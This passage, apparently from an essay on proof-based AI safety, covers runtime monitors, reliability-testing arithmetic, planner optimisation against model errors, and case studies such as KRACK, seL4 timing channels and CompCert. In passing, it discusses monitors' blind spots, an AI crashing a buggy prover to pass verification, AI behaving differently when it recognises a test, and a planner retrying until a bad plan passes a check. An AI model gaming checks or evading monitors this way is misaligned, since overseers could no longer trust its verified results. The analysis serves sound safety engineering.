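For the battery, let x be the cells' temperature above that of the incoming coolant, and suppose the real x can exceed the proportional model's prediction by up to s degrees per step. At x = 30 and full power the model predicts 29, so the proof still works if s is at most 1. The monitor can then accept any reading within 1 degree of the prediction. If the capped model is true, a battery run at full power from a cold start triggers the alarm after 2 hours and 55 minutes, at about 51 °C, which is 45 minutes before the cells would pass 55 °C. The monitor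 therefore makes the proof useful even though the proportional model is wrong about the pump, because it reports the error in time.

### What the monitor cannot see

A monitor can compare only the quantities in its model. In the heatwave described earlier, warm coolant takes the cells past their limit while x follows the proportional model's predictions exactly, so the monitor accepts every reading. The monitor, like the model it was derived from, leaves out the weather.

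The monitor can also miss a faulty sensor. If the thermometer always reads 3 degrees low, the old and new readings are both too low, and the mismatch in the monitor's equation is only 0.3 degrees. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state. An engineer still has to supply a bound on the sensors' error, which requires evidence about the sensors.

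Slow drift is another difficulty. In an eight-hour trial at 80% power with the pump's limit, the cells would end up at 49 °C instead of 41 °C. The monitor would not raise an alarm, because no single step departs from the model by as much as 1 degree. The monitor has not failed, since the proof allows for such departures and the cells are still below 55 °C. But an engineer who wants to know whether the model is right should also check its predictions over several hours.

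The monitor gets data about the system only when the sensors take a reading. To draw conclusions about the time between readings or about the future, Mitsch and Platzer need a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Without that limit, the monitor still detects deviations at each reading, but the fallback can only try to reduce the harm.

Using a learned world model as the monitor would add another risk. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. If the AI planning the actions and the monitor checking them use the same model, they will share its errors.

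### A backup that can be trusted

An alarm is useful only if the system can respond to it safely. ModelPlex builds on an older design called Simplex, in which a simple trusted controller takes over from a complicated one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors check the physics as well as the controller's decisions, and that they come with a proof of correctness.

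In ModelPlex, the fallback action comes from the verified controller in the model. This works well when the software has made a bad decision and the model is sound. It is less reassuring when the physical system has departed from the model, because the proof that the fallback is safe depends on the model. The safety argument then relies on an assumed bound on the size of the departure, and that bound has to be right.

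A backup is better if it relies on weaker assumptions. The limiter described earlier, which reduces the battery's power as the cells approach 55 °C, needs no equation for the cooling, so an alarm about the pump does not undermine it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest several levels of backup for a self-driving car. They want its monitors to act before the car leaves the conditions its world model covers.

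The backup must also be tolerable to use. The utility can switch its battery off with little disruption on most evenings, but not while the battery is powering a hospital during a blackout. A car can often pull over, but an aircraft has to keep flying. If an AI that gives medical advice stops responding, a patient may be left without help. In such cases the backup needs a safety argument almost as demanding as the original one.

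### Short deployments and small errors

Even a rare modelling error becomes likely over a long deployment. By the bound given at the start, a proved policy stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, provided the chance of an error at each step is at most ε whatever happened before. The errors don't have to be independent, because the bound comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding an error at each step, given that none has happened so far. The true probability of staying safe can be higher, because many errors do no harm.

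With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An error rate of one in 10,000 therefore gives little assurance over five weeks of five-minute decisions. Raising the bound to 99% requires an ε of about one in a million.

How many trials would support that figure? If the true error rate were ε or higher, the chance of N independent trials without an error would be at most (1 − ε)^N. For 95% confidence, N must be large enough to make this chance 5% or less:

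N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

For an ε of one in a million, N is about three million. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment of any length has at least a 99% chance of running without error, testers need about 298 times as many error-free steps as the deployment contains.

| Length of deployment | Steps | Largest ε for a 99% bound | Error-free trials needed | Time on one battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
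| Four hours | 48 | 0.00021 | 14,300 | 50 days |
| One day | 288 | 0.000035 | 86,000 | 298 days |
| Five weeks | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 28 years |
| One year | 105,120 | 0.0000001 | 31 million | 298 years |

This is why proponents favour short deployments. Fifty days of testing is practical, and a hundred identical batteries could supply three million trials in under four months. But if each deployment has a 1% chance of an error, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one. The benefit of short deployments comes from what people do between them, such as comparing the records with the model, inspecting the pump, and stopping if something looks wrong.

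A monitor can reduce the number of trials needed much further. Suppose the utility runs about 30,000 error-free trials, enough to show that the model errs in at most one step in 10,000. It then creates 299 faults, such as a blocked pipe or a stopped pump, and the monitor and backup handle all of them, which supports the claim that they miss at most 1% of faults. Multiplying the two rates gives at most one harmful error in a million steps, after about 30,000 trials instead of three million. Each claim has 95% confidence, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. The calculation assumes that real faults resemble the staged ones, which would not be true of a fault the monitor cannot detect, such as the heatwave.

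Whether the trials are independent matters just as much. Three million readings at 70% power are very little evidence about full power. The utility also learns much less from consecutive readings on one warm afternoon than from the same number spread over different seasons and pumps.

### What testers of critical software concluded

Specialists in aircraft and reactor software worked through this arithmetic in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure, and one with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

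They then looked for ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the fall in the failure rate. In a program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as researchers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

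Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, a system that runs once per second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing each hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They add that an experiment can refute independence but cannot confirm it for very reliable systems, because the failures that matter are too rare to observe. A developer who tests several AI-written world models together would have the same difficulty.

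Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a system sees it work for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will work for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For the battery, a 99% chance of 10,000 more steps without an error requires 990,000 error-free steps in testing, about a third of the number in the calculation above. The two methods measure confidence differently, but both require testing for far more steps than the deployment will run.

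An observer who already has good reason to trust a system needs less testing, so Littlewood and Strigini asked where that trust could come from. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is far too low for an aircraft. A proof helps, but it applies to a description of the product and its environment, which may not match reality. Bridge engineers allow for this mismatch by making the bridge stronger than necessary, but software usually has no comparable measure of stress. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining tests, proofs and past experience supports stronger claims than any one alone, though still not strong enough for the most demanding requirements.

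The two papers differ mainly in how general a limit they draw. Butler and Finelli see a choice between accepting a lower standard of reliability and giving up on measuring it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini think the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they deny having set any fixed numerical limit and urge engineers to favour designs that make evidence easier to collect. Ashmore supports this more flexible view in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), arguing that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

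The battery is one of the easier cases because a utility can accept a much higher failure rate than an airline, and the cells change slowly enough for people to intervene. Butler and Finelli also calculate that a system receiving one input a day could be tested to aircraft standards in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But only software tests can run that fast, not physical tests such as warming the cells.

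Cheaper computing has changed the problem since 1993 but hasn't removed it. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that testers could now simulate very large numbers of trials, so doubt shifts to whether the simulated surroundings are right and whether the program that checks the results is reliable. People can settle much of this doubt by careful checking when software has a clear specification, but they can test a world model's prediction conclusively only by comparing it with the event it predicts.

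When a trial reveals an error, an AI can rewrite the world model within seconds, but the new version may contain a new error. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a repair to critical software except a long period of operation without failure. A developer who revises the model after each deployment can carry over evidence about unchanged parts if the revision did not affect them. Otherwise the count of three million starts again.

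All these calculations also depend on their assumptions being right. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) reports that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident probabilities turn out to be wrong surprisingly often, and does not attribute this to dishonesty.

### When conditions change

A trial measures how a system performs under that trial's conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no method for predicting reliability in one environment from tests in another.

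Staged tests can greatly understate the error rate in use if even a small share of steps occur under new conditions. Suppose the trials support an error rate of one in a million per step, but 1% of the steps in use occur under new conditions where the rate is one in 1,000. The average rate is then about 11 in a million, and the chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error falls from 99% to 90%.

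Some changes come from outside, such as aging battery cells or a hot summer after a mild one, and others come from the AI itself. If hundreds of utilities install the same battery controller, all the batteries will charge when electricity is cheap. This raises the price at those hours and changes the price pattern on which the controller was tested. Dalrymple and colleagues write that using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift.

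An AI may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which Dalrymple and colleagues count among the reasons why testing alone cannot give strong guarantees. A proof that covers every possible controller avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on how the AI behaved in the trial. But the AI's behaviour can still limit the evidence for the world model. If the controller requests no more than 70% power during the trial, for whatever reason, the utility does not learn whether the model is accurate at higher power. Engineers should therefore choose the test conditions themselves instead of leaving them to the controller.

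Developers can respond by keeping the system within tested conditions and monitoring for departures. The utility could, for instance, add the coolant's temperature to the quantities it monitors and return to 70% power whenever the coolant is warmer than in any trial. This protects against every change that someone thought to measure. It also limits what the AI may do in new situations, where people may most want its help.

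### How a planner selects a model's errors

A second reason for caution applies even if the world stays the same. A planner uses the model to compare many plans and carries out the one with the best predicted result. That plan may rank first because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans. Each independently has a 1% chance that the model wrongly rates it as safe and as better than every sound plan. The chance that at least one plan is wrongly rated in this way is

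1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The planner picks the plan with the highest rating, so it will almost certainly pick a bad one. A tester who drew plans at random would find that the model rated 99% of them correctly. That result would be accurate, but it would give almost no information about the plan the planner chooses.

This figure is extreme because it assumes independence. Plans that depend on the same equation tend to be right or wrong together, and if all 1,000 shared a single possible error, the chance would be only 1%. But dependence doesn't always lower the risk. In the proportional model, the most profitable plans use full power, where the model is untested, so a planner looking for profit would run into this error after comparing very few plans.

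Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in learned world models, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so the planner's search determines which of the model's errors matter. They add that an AI trained on a model's imagined experience can retain the model's errors even after developers remove the model. Their example of harm is a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle and plans a path through it. The simulated software team described earlier is a measured case. There, a planner that relied on a language model's poor predictions earned less than random actions, although unreadable replies may explain part of the loss.

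### Testing the chosen plans and limiting the search

The most direct remedy is to test the planner's chosen plans in a separate simulator or a short real trial. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans are bad and rank above all the sound ones, and a test catches 90% of bad plans. If people stop and investigate after the first rejection, a bad plan gets through only 10% of the time. But if the planner submits its next choice after each rejection, the chance that one of the ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Repeated attempts let the planner search for a plan that passes the test, even if the plan is bad, so developers have to limit the attempts or treat each rejection as evidence against the model.

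They can also limit the search. With ten candidates instead of 1,000, the chance of including a bad plan that would win falls to about 10%. A planner could also choose at random among its 100 highest-rated plans, with a 10% chance of picking one of the ten bad ones. Both methods reduce performance somewhat, since the planner will often miss the best sound plan. A third method subtracts a penalty from the rating of any plan that leads into unfamiliar conditions. For the battery, a penalty on power above 70% would work well because the utility knows where its records stop. A penalty works less well when the model is confident but wrong in conditions that look familiar.

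Stopping early helps with the remaining errors. The planner carries out a few steps, the monitor compares the results with the predictions, and the planner plans again from the latest readings. The utility can also raise the power gradually, from 70% to 75% and then to 80%, and let the planner use each level only after enough trials at that level. A planner restricted this way can exploit only errors that the trials had a chance to reveal. The method needs small actions whose effects appear quickly, as the battery's do. It doesn't suit the release of a genetically modified insect into the wild, which can't be undone after the first unexpected reading.

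## What happened when proofs met real systems

Engineers proved theorems about working software long before anyone suggested doing so for AI, so there is a record of how well their models matched reality. When a verified system fails, investigators can usually trace the fault to the proof, the specification, or the model of the software's environment. In the cases below, the fault was almost never in the proof.

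### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that store copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when machines crash and messages get lost. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three such systems with machine-checked proofs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). The developers of IronFleet and Verdi had set out to prove that the group behaves like a single machine handling one request at a time. Chapar's developers had proved a weaker property, that nobody sees an effect without its cause.

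The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and specifications and testing the systems, in part with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that coordinate the computers, which are the hardest part to program and were the main subject of the proofs.

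The shim-layer bugs are failures of model adequacy, because each proof assumed something false about the network, the disk or the memory. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers every message once. The real program used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose messages or deliver them twice. In one test, a client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" elsewhere. The network then delivered the "NA" message again, and the server overwrote "Request" with it. A third client could now read the reply but not the request that had caused it, which the theorem rules out. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the theorem holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes.

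Verdi's shim layer erased the old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. Another Verdi bug was in code generated from the verified program itself. When a recovering machine was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof covered what the function computes, but not how much memory it uses.

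IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The program did so anyway, but when researchers changed seven lines to disable this feature, it still passed verification. A request to add one to a counter could then have added two. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification left this out but did not consider it a bug, because they understood the intended property differently, and a proof checker could not have settled that disagreement.

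The most alarming bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a prover that could not start because its libraries were incompatible. A second tool read the message that verification had finished but stopped before the one reporting that the prover had failed, so it accepted every program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The code that reasons about proofs was not at fault, but IronFleet's tools are much larger than Lean's kernel. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of such tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary. The same would apply to an AI rewarded whenever its program passes, because crashing the prover may be the easiest way to pass.

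For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 confirmed bugs that users and developers had reported in four unverified systems over one year. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the verified protocols' better record to redundancy. A protocol bug survives only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a matching fault in the specification or the verifier hides it.

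The same figures show the limits of what the proofs achieved. The twelve bugs are about 2% of the 555, while 390, or 70%, were in storage and management tools. The verified prototypes lacked many of those tools' features. The researchers warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are larger and have many more users.

Still, most of the mismatches between model and reality were in a few hundred lines of interface code and specification per system. The researchers wrote tests for those parts, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

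### A Wi-Fi proof that survived the attack

When a laptop joins a WPA2 Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new session key. In 2005, researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both sides' identities. Others had proved the main encryption method secure, provided it never reuses a packet number with the same key.

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could nevertheless read the traffic. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes the steps of the attack, known as KRACK:

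1. The laptop receives the third message, replies with the fourth, installs the session key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning.
2. The attacker, who is relaying the messages, blocks the fourth one.
3. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.

The encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the packet number, flipping a bit of the packet wherever the stream has a 1. Suppose the stream begins 0110 and the packet begins 1010, so the laptop transmits 1100. Packets often have predictable contents, so an attacker who guesses 1010 can compare it with 1100 and recover the stream. When the laptop reuses the packet number for another packet and transmits 1001, the attacker applies the same stream and reads 1111.

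Both theorems are still true. The attack does not reveal the session key or let the attacker pose as either side during the handshake. The cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) how the attack had gone unnoticed despite the proof. Vanhoef answers that the proofs did not model when a device should install the key. The encryption had its own proof, which required packet numbers never to repeat, and nobody had shown that the handshake would ensure this.

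Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading an operating system's Wi-Fi code, when he wondered what would happen if the program made the call that installs the key a second time. He and Piessens then found that every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Windows and iOS resisted the version above only because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message. A device proved to follow the standard would therefore still have had the flaw.

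The first repairs were also flawed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a countermeasure and argued for it informally, and the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It includes repeated messages, key installation and a power-saving sleep mode that looks irrelevant to security but had made another attack possible. It also lets the attacker exploit a repeated packet number. Without countermeasures, the model reproduces KRACK. With some of the later countermeasures added, a theorem prover confirmed that the keys stay secret and that the handshake still authenticates both sides.

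An attack revealed the facts that the first model lacked. Once Cremers and colleagues added them, proof was better than informal argument at telling which repairs work and which only look adequate.

### What a processor reveals through timing

The seL4 microkernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers proved that its C code does what its specification requires. They also proved that a program cannot alter data without permission (integrity) or learn data it has no right to see (confidentiality). In slides from May 2013, NICTA, the Australian institute where they worked, presented the confidentiality theorem for all 8,830 lines of C and noted that it "doesn't cover timing channels" (NICTA, 2013).

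Nearly five years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that use such a channel. A modern processor guesses what a program will do next and begins the work early. If it guessed wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose a secret digit is 7, and an attacker tricks the processor into a wrong guess that makes it fetch item 7 from a list of ten. The attacker then measures how long each item takes to read. Item 7 arrives fastest, which reveals the digit.

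A proof about which program may read which memory does not rule this out, because the attacker never reads the secret directly. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the traditional interface between hardware and software does not describe how fast the hardware works, and that caches and similar features lie below it. The kernel's code and the proof were both correct, but the model could not represent the leak.

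The seL4 developers publish their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can flow. "We know this not to be the case," the developers write, adding that the theorem is still valid but covers only the channels in the model.

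Integrity does not depend on that assumption, so the same hardware model can be adequate for a specification about altering data but not for one about leaking it.

The developers prove a set of conditions to justify how the kernel itself uses memory, but the proof assistant does not force them to include every condition that matters. In the list, they ask readers to trust that they included them all, and acknowledge that they could have missed some through human error.

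The seL4 developers have since removed some assumptions. In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler that translates C into machine instructions. The developers later extended the proof to the machine code on some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The project advised dealing with timing channels "empirically", meaning by measurement.

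Such measurements showed why better software would not be enough. Heiser (2018) reported tests of five processors, with and without the available defences, in which every processor leaked through at least one channel that the operating system could not close. On one Intel chip, the defences reduced the leak through the main data cache by 99%. But on all three Intel chips, they made no difference to the leak through the processor's record of recent branches (points where a program can go one way or another).

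The researchers therefore asked for different hardware. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formally specifies what the hardware must provide and connects these requirements to seL4's existing proofs. Sison reports that a research processor developed with ETH Zürich now has the missing features. It can clear its internal records when the kernel switches between programs, wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, and divide its largest cache among programs.

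The kernel could instead have overwritten the caches with harmless data, but to verify that, Sison's group would have needed an exact model of how every cache selects what to discard, which manufacturers are unlikely to disclose. An instruction that clears the caches completely needs only a simple model. This is the same approach as limiting the grid battery to 70% power. The work has taken years, though, and the proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on such hardware is still unfinished.

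Sison describes another gap above the kernel, between its formal specification and the English manual that programmers rely on to learn what each request to the kernel does. The developers have proved that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification matches the manual. When colleagues verified a program that runs on seL4, they had to assume that the specification matches the manual. Sison says proofs of this are almost complete for some requests.

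### A compiler and a helicopter

The compiler CompCert provides some of the best evidence for proofs. Its developers proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the original C program requires, relative to formal models of C and of the processor's instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs.

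Each random program had to have exactly one correct result, which is difficult to ensure because the C standard leaves the effect of 191 kinds of mistake undefined. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. Like comparing the models in an ensemble, this method can miss an error that most of the compilers share.

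"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that three years of testing found more than 325 bugs. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including CompCert, which had been partly proved correct. CompCert's mistranslations came from parts that the proof did not cover. Fonseca and colleagues counted 11 bugs in CompCert.

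The proved parts of CompCert did much better. A passage from the study, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that CompCert had none of the errors that Csmith found in the middle stage of every other compiler, where the program is still being rearranged. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslation. This result depended on testing as well as proof, because testing had exposed the faults in the unproved parts.

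Later versions of CompCert still had bugs, but less dangerous ones. In a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a post by the Csmith researcher Regehr, someone who evidently works on CompCert recalls that after a larger integer type was added, Csmith found several missing cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. A programmer notices when a compiler stops, but may not notice a wrong translation. The same person says Csmith has also helped check the formal model of C, which the proof has to assume is correct.

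The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested proofs against deliberate attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started it in 2012 to protect vehicles from hackers. The programme's engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter, seL4 separated critical functions from less trusted software, such as the camera software.

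In 2015, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks with the helicopter. They started with control of one of the separated parts, which a real attacker would first have had to gain. They could not reach the flight controls from there, although hackers had taken over the vehicles' original software with little trouble.

Isolation held here because the hackers would have had to alter data to steer the helicopter from the camera, and seL4's integrity proof rules that out. A timing leak might have revealed a secret to them, but it would not have let them steer. The engineers did not have to verify the camera software, because the isolation theorem holds whatever that software does. The theorem leaves out some threats to the helicopter, such as forged satellite-navigation signals, just as the proof about the Perseverance lander's software left out the Martian wind.

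### Who can close the gap

In all of these cases, the gap could be narrowed because people had built the thing that the model left out. Two examples from less controllable settings show the contrast.

| What the model leaves out | What would close the gap | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and repeated messages (Chapar) | Acknowledging messages and discarding duplicates | The system's programmers |
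| Installing a key twice (WPA2) | A revised standard and updates for existing devices | A standards body and many manufacturers |
| The time a memory read takes (seL4) | New processor features | Chip makers |
| How a patient responds to insulin | No complete remedy, though frequent blood tests help | Nobody fully |
| How other traders respond to a sale | No complete remedy, though limits on trading help | Nobody fully |

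The first three rows also differ in how long a repair takes. Chapar's programmers could correct their own code, but the makers of Wi-Fi devices had to coordinate, and fixing the timing channels required new processors. Even among engineered systems, the gap is harder to close when the missing fact concerns someone else's product.

Engineered environments also have the advantage of being documented. According to UDP's specification, messages may arrive twice, so Chapar's developers could have looked it up. The WPA2 standard describes the repeated third message, although someone had to find it in more than 3,000 pages. No comparable document describes how an individual patient's body will respond to a dose.

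Programmers can prove that an insulin pump's software calculates the dose prescribed by a formula, and engineers can test the motor that delivers it. But meals, exercise and illness also affect whether that dose keeps the patient's blood sugar within safe limits.

Markets add another difficulty, because people react to what the system does. Suppose a trading program buys shares at £50 each and may hold at most 1,000 of them. If its programmers prove that it never exceeds this limit, it cannot lose more than £50,000 on the shares it holds, whatever happens to the price. But to guarantee a loss of at most £5,000, they would have to show that the program can always sell before the price falls below £45. That depends on whether anyone else is buying, and other traders may stop buying when they see the program sell.

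Adversaries widen the gap even in engineered systems. A laptop can accidentally reinstall its Wi-Fi key if interference destroys the fourth message of the handshake. This may be rare, and it does no harm if nobody is listening. But an attacker can block the message every time and listen. How often the fault occurs in ordinary use is then a poor guide to the risk. The same is true when a planner searches through many plans.

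ARIA has turned its Safeguarded AI programme to cybersecurity, where people can repair the environment but opponents look for omissions. The results will show how well AI-written proofs and assumptions withstand attack.

### Which cases get into the record

These cases are not a representative sample. KRACK became famous because it broke a standard that billions of devices use, but a protocol that has been proved secure and remains unbroken receives no comparable coverage. CompCert and seL4 are flagship projects that experts spent years on, so they may give too favourable a picture of what an ordinary team could achieve.

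Fonseca and colleagues urge care in generalising from three research prototypes and 16 bugs, though they knew of no larger study of this kind. They focused on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in operating systems or hardware. In a mailing-list thread about the study, Jones (2017) objected to comparing verified systems with unverified ones. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software with the same resources. A team that put the resources needed for a proof into additional testing might also have found many protocol bugs.

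A comparison within CompCert partly answers this objection. The same group produced its proved and unproved parts, and the mistranslations were in the unproved parts, so the developers' skill cannot fully explain the difference. But the comparison does not settle Jones's question about cost, and the proved parts may differ from the unproved ones in other ways.

The word "verified" also covers very different results. A proof that a program never divides by zero and a proof that its machine code always does what the specification requires both count as verification. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk about seL4, Andronick rates such claims by the strength of the proved property and by how far the model is from the real system. A success rate that combined these kinds of proof would be hard to interpret.

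The systems whose proofs now appear to have held up may contain omissions that nobody has noticed. In 2016, a list of successful proofs could have included the Wi-Fi handshake, which had gone 13 years without anyone finding a weakness in its design. The hackers had only six weeks with the helicopter, and Csmith could not test programs with features it did not generate, such as floating-point numbers.

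The largest bias in the record probably comes from the choice of what to verify. People verify compilers, kernels and protocols partly because they can write precise models of them. Systems whose surroundings are too poorly understood for a proof never enter the record, so the record's successes are likely to overstate how widely the methods work.
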